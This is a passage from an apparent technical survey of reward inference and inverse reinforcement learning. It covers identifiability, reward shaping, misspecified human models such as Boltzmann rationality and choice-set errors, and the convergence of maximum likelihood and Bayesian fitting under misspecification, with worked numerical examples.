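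Their example for transition probabilities is a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to move right goes straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. Suppose one reward gives 1 for each of these outcomes, and another gives 2 for either diagonal and −1 for going straight. Both average 1. If the signs are reversed for moves to the left, both average −1 there, so the two rewards are equivalent for every action. On a grid that isn't slippery, the agent always goes straight, so it would move right under the first reward and left under the second.

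Letting the reward depend only on the state and action might avoid this. Skalse and Abate point out that this restriction rules out redistribution on its own, but shaping averaged over the next states is still possible. In the example above, suppose B now reaches $s_1$ only half the time and otherwise ends the episode with no further reward. The true value of B falls to 0.54, but its value under the shaped reward is 5.04, because the shaped reward still gives 9 for choosing B.

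These are worst-case results. A method that penalizes large rewards would not return a potential of 10, which is large in a problem whose rewards are 1 and 1.2. But the penalty is an assumption about what people value, and the demonstrations can't confirm it.

### Evidence from more than one environment

For the maximum causal entropy model, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe all the rewards $r(s,a)$ that fit a policy $\pi$. One can choose any function $v$ on states, and exactly one reward then produces $\pi$ with $v$ as its value function:

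$$r(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[v(s')\big].$$

With 100 states and 4 actions, the reward consists of 400 numbers. The policy gives only 300 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. The remaining 100 are the values of $v$. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones. The data still leave shaping undetermined there, along with the rewards of events with probability zero.

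Rewards that depend only on the state can sometimes avoid this ambiguity. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) shows that such a reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if constant functions are the only functions $\Phi$ for which $\Phi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s') \mid s,a]$ is the same for all actions in each state. Roughly, the available actions have to lead to different enough next states.

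Otherwise the remedy is a second environment. Cao and colleagues consider two people, or one person in two settings, with the same reward but different discounts or transition probabilities. Let $\tilde\gamma$ and $\tilde s'$ be the discount and next state in the second setting. The pair is "value-distinguishing" if

$$w(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[w(s') \mid s,a\big] = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\tilde w(\tilde s') \mid s,a\big]$$

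for all $s$ and $a$ only when at least one of $w$ and $\tilde w$ is constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition as the absence of two potentials, one for each environment, whose effects on the reward are identical. If the pair is value-distinguishing, either the two policies together determine the reward up to a constant, or no reward fits both. The second outcome would show that the assumptions are wrong, which a single environment could never do, since some reward always fits one policy in which every action has positive probability.

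For example, with $\beta = 1$, the log odds of choosing B over A are 0.08 at a discount of 0.9 and −0.4 at a discount of 0.5. The reward at $s_1$ is multiplied by the discount, so the difference of 0.48 must equal 0.4 times that reward. The reward is therefore 1.2, which rules out the shaped version's −8.8, and the immediate reward must be 1 higher for A than for B. Only a constant added to both immediate rewards stays unknown, because nothing leads back to $s_0$, and that constant doesn't affect the choice.

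Cao and colleagues warn that the result is sensitive to error if the environments are too alike. With discounts of 0.9 and 0.89, the log odds would differ by only 0.012, and an error of 0.01 in that difference would change the estimated reward at $s_1$ by 1. With discounts of 0.9 and 0.5, the same error would change it by 0.025. Making a person adopt a new discount is also hard, so in practice the second environment usually needs different transition probabilities. The theorem then requires the person's reward for each action in each state to be the same in both environments. This condition may fail if the person cares where the action leads.

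Full identification isn't always necessary for transfer. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a 2022 theorem that environments with linearly independent transition matrices guarantee transfer even if part of the reward stays unknown. For games in which one player responds to another, *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) looks for a reward that at least approximately reproduces the responding player's best responses, rather than the exact reward. But it describes cases in which observing one fixed pair of policies is not enough even for this, whichever policy the first player uses.

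### When the human model is also unknown

Everything so far has assumed that the human model is correct. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) asked whether a method could learn the human model and the reward together from behaviour. They call the human model a planner, a function $p$ that turns a reward $R$ into a policy. A pair $(p,R)$ fits a person whose policy is $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. Without further assumptions, every reward fits every policy, because some planner produces $\pi$ whatever the reward. They also apply an earlier result on corrupted rewards to show that, for any policy the machine follows, some reward makes its regret at least half the largest possible regret.

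A natural response is to prefer the simplest pair that fits. Take the owner who keeps pushing the robot's arm down. A sensible explanation is that the owner wants a low cup and is reasonably good at getting it, but three degenerate explanations fit just as well:

- The owner wants nothing and pushes regardless. The reward is zero, and the planner always outputs the observed policy.
- The owner values each push for its own sake. The reward is 1 for whatever the owner does and 0 for anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
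- The owner hates each push but always does the worst thing available. Both the reward and the planner of the previous explanation change sign.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces the pair. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. The degenerate pairs need little more than a copy of the policy, so they are within a small constant of the simplest possible explanation. A fourth alternative reverses the sensible explanation, so that the owner wants a high cup and plans as badly as possible. The reversal adds only a few instructions to the program, so simplicity barely distinguishes the true reward from its opposite. Observing the owner in more kitchens wouldn't help either, since the sensible pair and its reversal predict the same behaviour in all of them.

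These results depend on the programming language and on the size of the constants. One could design a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest program, but Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring a "reasonable" one, in which simple operations such as changing a sign have short programs. If each extra bit halves a pair's prior probability, a ten-bit difference in length makes the shorter pair about a thousand times more probable, so a simplicity prior might still strongly favour the true reward over its opposite.

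Favoring simpler pairs doesn't help rule out the degenerate ones if the sensible pair is much more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is but don't prove it. They argue that a sensible planner must include a lot of detail about human error. For example, in one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, so we can't tell from the policy alone which planner is sensible.

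Armstrong and Mindermann propose adding "normative assumptions", assumptions about people's rewards or rationality that observation can't supply. They infer that people must already share such assumptions, because people often agree about what others want. Another approach first learns the human model from tasks with known rewards, then uses it to infer unknown rewards. This avoids learning both from the same behaviour, but it assumes that people make the same kinds of mistakes in both sets of tasks. Skalse and Abate report that a 2019 study that learned the human model and the reward in separate steps met significant practical difficulties.

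### A unique answer that is wrong

Even with the right human model, a method must choose among the rewards that fit the data. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) uses a normalisation constraint to select one reward from each set of equivalent rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) gets a unique solution from an "anchor function", which fixes a weighted average of the rewards in each state. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) favours rewards that are sparse, with most entries zero, or that have a simple matrix structure. All three methods restrict the reward class or rank the rewards within it.

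Skalse and Abate show that a smaller class of rewards never increases ambiguity and can remove the obstacles to transfer. For example, if the class contains only rewards for a single step, no two of them differ by shaping. But the guarantee applies only if the true reward is in the class.

Suppose a designer normalises the A-or-B example by setting the rewards for A and for the last step to 0. Then the only reward that fits the person's choices at a discount of 0.9 is 0.08 for B. It predicts the observed 52 percent exactly, but it favours B by 0.08 at every discount, whereas the true reward favours A by 0.4 at a discount of 0.5. Preferring sparse rewards does not recover the true reward either. Three rewards with a single non-zero entry fit the choices: 0.08 for B, −0.08 for A, or about 0.089 for the last step. All three favour B at every discount above zero, and the true reward is not among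 them because it has two non-zero entries.

Data from a discount of 0.5 would reveal the error. The person would choose B only 40 percent of the time, and no reward in any of these restricted classes predicts both 52 percent at the first discount and 40 percent at the second. Without those data, the normalised reward is unique and fits perfectly, but it leads to the wrong choice.

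## Choosing a model of how people act on their preferences

A method that infers reward from behaviour keeps its human model fixed and adjusts only the reward. If the human model is wrong, the method treats the person's mistakes, ignorance and habits as things the person wants. How badly this distorts the inferred reward depends on the kind of error and on how many reward functions the method can fit.

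### What people can do, know and plan

Steinhardt and Evans (2017) collected examples of how wrong assumptions about people's actions can lead to wrong conclusions about their values. If a method assumes a person could have done something they couldn't, it may infer that they preferred not to do it. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, a method that assumes they knew this infers that they wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting a password, a method that assumes they remember it infers that they enjoy resetting it. Even deciding what counts as an action requires assumptions. When a pilot hits back at an attacker by reflex, an off-the-shelf program that labels actions in video has to treat the blow as either a choice or a reflex, and the video doesn't show which it was.

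In their simulated example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last. The method is given how unpleasant she finds the work and has to infer how much she values finishing. One version assumes that Alice acts optimally apart from random noise. After she has waited six days, it puts a very high probability on her caring less about finishing than about avoiding the work. When she does the task, its estimate returns to roughly where it began, because it can explain the whole sequence only as noise. Another version allows for hyperbolic discounting, in which people give extra weight to the immediate present. This version never puts a high probability on Alice caring too little about finishing to do the work.

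Suppose finishing a task is worth 4 to Alice, the work itself is worth −1, and the benefit arrives two days after the work. Alice divides the value of anything $d$ days away by $1+d$. Working today is worth $4/3 - 1 = 0.33$ to her, and working tomorrow is worth $4/4 - 1/2 = 0.5$, so she waits. She makes the same calculation every day until the deadline, when she does the work because the only alternative is to get nothing. A person without this bias who valued the task at 4 would have done it on the first day.

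Long-term plans are hard to infer because most records are short. A website may record that a student reads course notes every evening but not that the student later passes an exam and gets an internship. Steinhardt and Evans also imagine a person who does 99 days of boring work to reach a goal on day 100. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring work predicts 99 percent of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all of them, but if other small flaws make it wrong on two days, it scores lower than the model with the wrong reward. Steinhardt and Evans accept that the right model would also predict details, such as which topics the student reads about, but point out that simple models sometimes predict better than models of the underlying mechanism. For years, programs that predicted each word from the previous few words did better than programs that used grammatical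 structure.

### Options the person never considered

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies what happens when a robot is wrong about which options a person chose from. In its example, a shop sells an expensive bag of peanuts in flashy packaging and a cheaper, larger bag in dull packaging. The shopper notices only the expensive one and buys it. Suppose the true rewards are 1 for the expensive bag and 3 for the cheap one, and the robot considers these rewards and the swapped ones equally likely. If the robot assumes that a Boltzmann-rational shopper with $\beta = 1$ saw both bags, the purchase had a 12 percent chance under the true rewards and an 88 percent chance under the swapped ones, so the robot becomes 88 percent sure of the swapped rewards. If it had known that the shopper saw only one bag, it would have learned nothing from the purchase.

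Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in four simulated 20-by-20 grids, where the reward depended on lava, reaching a goal and the time taken. A simulated person demonstrated the best path from a limited set, and a robot inferred the reward from it while assuming the person had chosen from a different set. The true reward was always among those the robot considered. The table shows the average loss in true reward compared with a robot that knew the person's options. Each row averages 24 cases.

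| Best path in either set | Robot's assumed set | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| Available to the person | Omits some of the person's options | 0.04 |
| Available to the person | Adds options the person lacked | −0.04 |
| Available to the person | Does both | −0.001 |
| Not available to the person | Adds options the person lacked | 0.228 |
| Not available to the person | Does both | 2.059 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so most errors did not change the robot's behaviour enough to matter. The average in the last row comes from a few large losses, the worst of which was 24.7. In one example, the person had only two poor paths to choose from and took the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed a set of options that left out the other poor path and included several shorter paths with less lava. The person's choice was the worst in that set, so the robot inferred that the person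 liked lava and long journeys.

The effects in the first two rows cancel exactly. If the person would choose the same path from either set, swapping the person's set with the robot's turns a loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected loss is therefore zero when each pair of sets is as likely as its reverse. They suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, which makes the disasters in the last row less likely. The peanut example is an exception, because a shopper who sees only one option may be buying the worst option in the robot's set.

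The choice sets in these experiments were random, but real people omit options systematically. In another test, the simulated person considered only paths that end at the goal, even though a better path avoided the lava without reaching the goal. The robot assumed the person had rejected that path, and lost 0.666.

### A definition of robustness

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which errors in a human model are harmless. Let $f$ be the assumed human model and $g$ the actual one, each a function that turns a reward into behaviour. With unlimited data, the method observes $g(r^*)$ and returns a reward $\hat r$ for which $f(\hat r) = g(r^*)$. The model $f$ is robust to $g$ if four conditions hold:

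- If $f(r_1) = g(r_2)$, then $r_1$ and $r_2$ are equivalent. Any reward that explains the behaviour is therefore as good as the true one.
- Every behaviour that $g$ can produce, $f$ can also produce from some reward.
- If $f(r_1) = f(r_2)$, then $r_1$ and $r_2$ are equivalent, so the method would succeed if $f$ were correct.
- $f$ and $g$ are different.

"Equivalent" can mean that two rewards have the same optimal policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies the same way. The third condition excludes cases where the person's errors happen to avoid the rewards that $f$ does not distinguish.

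If the third condition holds, the model $f$ is robust to a different $g$ exactly when a person who follows $g$ with any reward $r$ behaves as $f$ predicts for some reward equivalent to $r$. For example, a Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta = 2$ behaves like one with $\beta = 1$ whose rewards are twice as large. Doubling the rewards doesn't change the order of policies, so a method that assumes $\beta = 1$ gets the order right.

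### Which errors the standard models tolerate

A method that assumes people act optimally is not robust to any error in that assumption. Under the assumption, two rewards predict the same behaviour exactly when they have the same optimal actions. If people do not act optimally, their behaviour will differ from the prediction for at least one reward, and the method will attribute that behaviour to a reward with different optimal actions. Even when the assumption is correct, the method cannot learn how the true reward ranks all policies, except in an environment with one state and two actions.

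Boltzmann rationality tolerates more error. Skalse and Abate prove that it recovers the right optimal policies if and only if the person takes every action with nonzero probability and the best actions with the highest probability. Suppose three actions are worth 2, 1 and 0, and a person takes them 60, 10 and 30 percent of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the method infers values of 1.79, 0 and 1.10, up to a constant. It identifies the best action but reverses the other two, so if the best action later becomes unavailable, the agent will choose the action worth 0 over the one worth 1. The method is guaranteed to recover the full order of policies only if the person is Boltzmann-rational, though their $\beta$ may differ from the assumed one and may even vary with their reward.

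The maximum causal entropy model likewise recovers the full order only if everything except the weight $\alpha$ on randomness is correct. It isn't interchangeable with Boltzmann rationality, because a person who fits it may take a worse action more often than a better one. Suppose action A ends the episode with a reward of 1, while B gives no reward but leads to a state with four actions, each of which ends the episode with a reward of 1. At a discount of 0.9, A is worth 1 and B is worth 0.9. But with $\alpha = 1$, having four actions to choose from raises the soft value of B to $0.9 \times (1 + \log 4) = 2.15$, so the person takes B 76 percent of the time. A method that assumes Boltzmann rationality with $\beta = 1$ then infers that B is better by 1.15.

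None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount or wrong transition probabilities. In the previous section's example, action A gives a reward of 1, and action B gives 0 followed by 1.2. A Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta = 1$ and a discount of 0.9 chooses B with log odds of 0.08. If the method assumes a discount of 0.89, one reward that fits the person's choices perfectly gives 1 for A and 9.98 followed by −10 for B. At the person's real discount, B is then worth $9.98 - 9 = 0.98$, so the learned reward favours A even though the person prefers B.

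A small error in the transition probabilities can do the same. If a method assumes that an action leads to either of two outcomes with probability 0.5, it treats rewards of 0 for both outcomes as equivalent to rewards of 1,000 for one and −1,000 for the other. If the real probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49, the action's expected reward is 0 in the first case and 20 in the second.

Skalse and Abate prove in their longer paper that a nearly correct discount does not guarantee a nearly correct reward, although in 2023 they had expected it to lead to one. However small the error in the discount or the transitions, the method can't guarantee a STARC distance below 0.5 from the true reward (the maximum is 1). The discount result requires that actions affect where the agent goes. It applies to any human model whose predictions don't change under potential shaping of the reward, and the transition result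 applies to any whose predictions don't change when reward is redistributed over next states. A more psychologically realistic model may therefore not help.

They also consider a person whose behaviour is always within some small distance of what the model predicts. If the model's predicted behaviour changes continuously with reward, it cannot guarantee a STARC distance below 1, however small the deviation. The problem comes from people who hardly care which action they take. At $\beta = 1$, someone who values one action 0.01 more than another takes it 50.25 percent of the time, so a deviation of half a percentage point can make them look like someone with the opposite preference, who takes it 49.75 percent of the time.

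Excluding small rewards doesn't solve this, because a person choosing between large rewards of 100.005 and 99.995 still chooses almost at random. Very decisive people cause a different problem, because their choices barely show how they rank the actions they reject. Whether three actions are worth 100, 50 and 0 or 100, 0 and 50, a Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta = 1$ takes the first almost every time.

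### Robustness with a limited reward class

The second condition requires that, for each behaviour the person might show, some reward explains it. When all rewards are allowed, Boltzmann rationality meets this condition for any policy that takes every action with positive probability, because some reward makes the value of each action equal to the logarithm of its probability. The main theorems therefore apply when the human model is wrong and the reward class contains every reward.

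An appendix to the longer paper restricts the rewards to a smaller set but still assumes that the set contains both the true reward and the learned one. Under this assumption, a restriction can remove some of the damage. For instance, if no two rewards in the set differ by shaping, the general proof that a wrong discount is harmful no longer applies, though the model may still fail for other reasons. A Boltzmann model with the wrong transitions recovers the full order only if, for every reward in the set, the error changes nothing but the person's apparent $\beta$. Skalse and Abate also show that if a model isn't already robust in the sense of exact equivalence, no rule for choosing among the rewards that fit can make it so.

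They also state that any error that is harmless when all rewards are allowed remains harmless in a smaller set, but this overlooks the second condition. Suppose a robot's reward class fixes the reward for a waypoint at 1 and for doing nothing at 0, so that the robot only has to learn the reward for the goal. A person with $\beta = 2$ prefers the waypoint to doing nothing with log odds of 2, but a model with $\beta = 1$ predicts log odds of 1 whatever the reward for the goal. The wrong $\beta$ is harmless when all rewards are allowed, but here it means that no reward in the class explains the behaviour, even though the class contains the true reward. Weighted sums of features with free weights avoid this particular problem, because doubling all the weights gives another member of the class.

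### When a better human model gives a better reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan reached a more optimistic conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022). They describe the reward by parameters $\theta$ and measure the error in the learned reward as the squared distance between the learned parameters $\tilde\theta$ and the true ones $\theta^*$. They measure the error in the human model by the KL divergence between the person's actual choices, $\pi^*$, and the choices the model $\tilde\pi$ predicts.

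Hong and colleagues first prove that a small error in the human model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any environment with continuous actions, any human model and any finite set of demonstrations, they construct a hypothetical person for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest possible. This person's behaviour is arbitrarily close to the model in every state and for every reward, and their most likely actions are the ones in the data. The person strongly favours a tiny interval around each recorded action. The intervals are so narrow that the person's overall behaviour barely changes, but all the recorded actions fall inside them. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the person's bias has to match the data set and the recorded actions don't represent what the person usually does.

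Their positive theorem assumes strong log-concavity. This means that, as a function of $\theta$, the log probability of each action curves downwards everywhere by at least some constant $c > 0$. The theorem then gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi^*(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\,\|\,\tilde\pi(\cdot \mid s;\theta^*)\big)\Big],$$

where the average on the right is over states the person visits. With unlimited data, the reason is short. Let $L(\theta)$ be the average negative log probability that the model gives to the person's actions. Fitting minimises $L$, and the curvature means that $L(\theta^*)$ exceeds the minimum by at least $\tfrac{c}{2}\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2$. But $L(\theta^*)$ can't exceed the minimum by more than the KL divergence at $\theta^*$, because no model predicts the person better than the person's own probabilities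 do. This argument needs log-concavity only for the assumed model, which a designer can check.

The assumption can fail in simple cases. Hong and colleagues give a 3-by-3 grid in which going up is the best action when $\theta$ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not when it is between 4 and 6. The constant $c$ can also be very small. For a choice between two actions with log odds $\theta$, the curvature is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of one of them. At even odds the curvature is 0.25, so the factor $2/c$ is 8. At log odds of 5, the factor is about 300.

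Hong and colleagues also bound the KL divergence when the person discounts too heavily or has wrong beliefs about transitions. The bounds grow in proportion to the bias, but they are very loose. In their gridworld, with five actions, a goal reward of 3 and a discount of 0.98, a total error of 0.01 in the transition probabilities gives a bound of 750 nats.

Their experiments are more informative than those bounds. In an 8-by-4 gridworld, the agent moves in an unintended direction 30 percent of the time. Lava gives a reward of 0 and a waypoint gives 1, and the agent can't leave either. The method infers the goal's reward by choosing among 64 values between 1 and 4. The simulated people either underestimated the chance of slipping or were short-sighted. In three versions of the grid, the error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the KL divergence, and small divergences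 gave small errors.

The second task was Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The method inferred which of 32 possible horizontal positions the pad occupied, using 10,000 observations in each of 10 data sets. The results were similar for simulated players who misjudged the engine's sideways power and for players who were still learning.

For the human test, Hong and colleagues collected games from 10 people and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The human model was a mixture of this imitation policy and a near-optimal one, and the inferred position improved as the imitation policy's share grew. This is encouraging, but each experiment had only one unknown number. The models in the human test also moved directly towards the correct model, whereas a real designer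 might fix one bias and leave another in place.

### Why the two sets of theorems agree

Hong and colleagues assume that a single $\theta$ fits best, and strong log-concavity rules out different rewards that predict the same behaviour. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems have no single best fit, and that Hong and colleagues leave open whether log-concavity usually holds. Skalse and Abate's results about the discount and transitions depend on several rewards fitting equally well.

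In the choice between A and B, the theorem's bound depends on which rewards the method has to learn. Suppose it knows the rewards for A and for the first step of B and has to learn only the last reward. If it assumes a discount of 0.89 instead of 0.9, it solves $0.89x - 1 = 0.08$ and gets 1.213 instead of 1.2. Near the solution, $c$ is about 0.2 and the KL divergence is about 0.000018 nats, so the theorem bounds the error at about 0.013, almost exactly the actual error. If the method has to learn all three rewards, it can add 1 to the last reward and subtract 0.89 from the reward for the first step of B without changing any prediction. The curvature in that direction is zero, so the theorem gives no bound, and the method may return the −10 of the earlier example.

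The two papers also measure error differently. Hong and colleagues use the error in the reward's parameters, while Skalse and Abate use the STARC distance. Suppose the method learns 1.1 for the last reward. The parameter is off by only 0.1, but the agent now values B at 0.99, less than A, and chooses A. The STARC distance is at its maximum, because the agent makes the worst available choice. The loss is only 0.08, because A is worth almost as much as B. Skalse and Abate object that parameters can be close while behaviour is very different. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they can't bound the loss in an unknown environment, where small differences in reward may matter far more, so they bound the error in the parameters instead.

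Their optimism is most justified when a reward has a few parameters that each noticeably affect behaviour. It doesn't extend directly to large neural networks, where many parameter settings give the same reward function, so no single setting fits best.

### Comparing clips by reward or by regret

Human models for comparisons can be wrong too. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions*, proposed that people prefer the clip with the lower regret, not the one with the higher total reward. Without discounting or chance events, the regret of a clip $\xi$ that starts in state $s_0$ and ends in $s_{\text{end}}$ is

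$$\text{regret}(\xi) = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big),$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the best return available from state $s$. A clip therefore isn't penalised for starting in a bad position, and it gets credit for ending in a good one. Knox and colleagues found that this model predicted people's choices better than total reward did, and that the rewards it learned led to behaviour closer to what people wanted.

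The robot's owner from the first section preferred a clip in which the cup moved from 80 centimetres to 60 over one in which it rose from 20 to 40. Suppose the arm can move the cup 10 centimetres per step and the true reward is minus the height. The first clip has no regret, because lowering the cup was the best move at every step. In the second clip, the best return from 20 centimetres is −30. The clip earns −90, and bringing the cup down afterwards adds −60, so its regret is 120. With a weight $\theta$ on lowness, the owner picks the first clip with probability $\sigma(120\,\theta)$. The total-reward model could match that choice only by reversing the sign of the weight.

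This reversal happens because the reward class contains only rewards for height. If the class can also reward individual moves, the total-reward model can match all of the owner's choices with a reward of 0 for lowering the cup, −50 for raising it from 20 centimetres and −70 for raising it from 30. This is the true reward after potential shaping with $V^*$, and a robot that maximises it lowers the cup, as the owner wants.

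The regret model is harder to fit because it requires working out the best possible behaviour for every candidate reward. For a language model that gives one answer to each prompt, the difference in regret is the same as the difference in reward, because both answers start from the same prompt and nothing follows them.

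## What fitting converges to when every candidate is wrong

Skalse and Abate's definition of robustness requires some reward to reproduce the person's behaviour exactly. There may be no such reward if the reward class lacks the true one, or if the human model is wrong in a way that no reward can make up for. Fitting still returns a candidate, and statisticians worked out between the 1960s and the 1980s which one it converges to. The answer is essentially the same for maximum likelihood and Bayesian methods.

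### The candidate closest in KL divergence

Let $p_0$ be the true probabilities of a person's choices and let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the probabilities that two candidate rewards predict. The KL divergence of a candidate from the truth is $\mathrm{KL}(p_0\|p_k) = \mathbb{E}_{p_0}[\log p_0(x)/p_k(x)]$. After $n$ independent choices, the average log-likelihood ratio between the candidates approaches its expected value:

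$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p_1(x_i)}{p_2(x_i)} \;\to\; \mathbb{E}_{p_0}\Big[\log\frac{p_1(x)}{p_2(x)}\Big] = \mathrm{KL}(p_0\|p_2) - \mathrm{KL}(p_0\|p_1).$$

The last step adds and subtracts $\log p_0(x)$. If the first candidate has the smaller divergence, its lead in log-likelihood grows in proportion to $n$, so maximum likelihood eventually picks it. Bayesian posterior odds are the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, so the posterior also concentrates on that candidate unless its prior probability is zero.

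This is nearly a complete proof when there are finitely many candidates and a single closest one, but infinite classes need further conditions. *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (Fortunati, Gini and colleagues, 2017) reviews the results for maximum likelihood, which Huber proved in 1967 and White developed in 1982. If exactly one parameter setting minimises the KL divergence and it lies inside the allowed range, the estimate converges to it. Huber and White also derived a formula for the estimate's random error around this best-fitting parameter that holds when the model is wrong. Error bars based on that formula don't measure the distance to the truth, even when they are narrow.

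Fortunati and colleagues give the example of a user who estimates a variance while wrongly assuming that the mean is zero. If the true mean is 3 and the true variance is 1, the estimate converges to $1 + 3^2 = 10$. The model has no parameter for the mean, so the variance estimate includes the mean's square. Similarly, the robot without a table feature changed its weight on laptop distance to account for the owner's push.

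*On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) traces the Bayesian result back to Berk in 1966. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended it to classes that a finite list of parameters can't describe. The extension requires that the prior put enough probability near the closest candidate, that the class not be too complex, and that the smallest divergence be finite. That divergence is infinite if every candidate gives zero probability to something the person sometimes does, which can happen when the human model allows no mistakes.

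In reward learning there is often no unique closest reward, because potential shaping changes the reward without changing what the standard models predict for demonstrations. Fitting then converges to the best available predictions but not to a single reward. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a policy to comparisons without a separate reward model, also converges to the closest policy in its class.

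### Near-certainty about a false candidate

Suppose a person picks option A over option B 60 percent of the time. One candidate reward predicts 50 percent and the other predicts 80 percent, so both are wrong. Their divergences from the truth, in nats, are

$$0.6\log\frac{0.6}{0.5} + 0.4\log\frac{0.4}{0.5} \approx 0.020, \qquad 0.6\log\frac{0.6}{0.8} + 0.4\log\frac{0.4}{0.2} \approx 0.105.$$

The difference is about 0.085 nats per choice. If the two candidates start with equal probability, the expected log-odds after 100 choices are about 8.5 in favour of the first. That is some 4,700 to 1, so a Bayesian method would be almost certain of the first candidate even though it is false.

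The odds vary a lot between sets of 100 choices, because each choice of A instead of B divides them by four. If the person picks A at least 67 times, which has a probability of about 9 percent, the 80 percent candidate is ahead. By 1,000 choices, the expected log-odds are about 85 and such a reversal is very unlikely.

The posterior can strongly favor the best candidate even when that candidate fits badly, because the expected log-odds depend only on the difference between the candidates' divergences. Two candidates with divergences of 1.020 and 1.105 nats would give the same expected log-odds after 100 choices as the pair in the example, though both would predict the person's choices very poorly. Detecting a bad fit takes a separate test, such as comparing predicted with observed frequencies, and the posterior can concentrate on one candidate before such a test has much power. In the example,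 60 choices of A out of 100 are only two standard deviations from the 50 that the winning candidate predicts.

### The winner depends on the sampled situations

When choices depend on the situation, the relevant divergence is an average over the situations in the data. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, write it as

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_0\|p_\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big],$$

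where $D$ is the distribution from which the situations come. If one candidate matches the person in every situation, its average is zero whatever $D$ is. If every candidate is wrong somewhere, $D$ decides which mistakes count most.

Suppose people compare answers that differ in length by 100 words. They choose the longer answer 70 percent of the time on technical questions and 30 percent of the time on casual ones. The reward class has only one weight, on length, so it must predict the same percentage for both kinds of question. If 80 percent of the questions are technical, people choose the longer answer 62 percent of the time overall, and the best-fitting weight is 0.49 per 100 words. If only 20 percent are technical, the overall figure is 38 percent and the best-fitting weight is −0.49. People have the same preferences in both cases, but the mix of questions determines whether the fitted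 reward trains a policy to write longer or shorter answers.

If the model had a separate weight for each kind of question, fitting it to either data set would give 0.85 for technical questions and −0.85 for casual ones. The proportions of technical and casual questions would affect only how quickly each estimate becomes accurate.

### Closeness in prediction and closeness in value

For some tasks, the closest candidate in KL divergence is also the most useful one. Grünwald and van Ommen show that in ordinary linear regression, it has the smallest average squared error. They warn that this agreement depends on the model and that minimizing KL divergence is often of no interest in itself.

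There is no such guarantee for choosing actions. In the 60 percent example, the winning candidate assigns A and B equal reward, so maximising that reward does not favour A. The losing candidate exaggerates the person's preference but correctly ranks A above B. If the first candidate predicted 45 percent instead of 50, fitting would still select it, because its divergence would be 0.045 nats, compared with 0.105 for the other. A policy that maximised its reward would then always choose B.

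Fitting also weights situations by how often they occur and not by how much is at stake. Suppose 99 percent of choices are everyday ones, in which A is worth 0.41 more than B and a Boltzmann-rational person with $\beta = 1$ picks A 60 percent of the time. In the remaining 1 percent, a safe option is worth 100 more than a dangerous one, and the person practically always takes it. Compare two candidates:

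| Candidate's predictions | Average KL divergence | Largest average loss in true reward per choice |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices exactly right, but only 40 percent for the safe option | 0.009 | 1.00 |
| The rare choice exactly right, but 50 percent for A in everyday choices | 0.020 | 0.40 |

The first candidate fits better, but a policy that maximises it takes the dangerous option every time. Giving 40 percent probability to a choice the person always makes adds $\log(1/0.4) = 0.92$ nats to the log loss each time, whether the stakes are 100 or a million. Because these choices are only 1 percent of the data, they add too little to the total loss to outweigh a slight error in the everyday choices.

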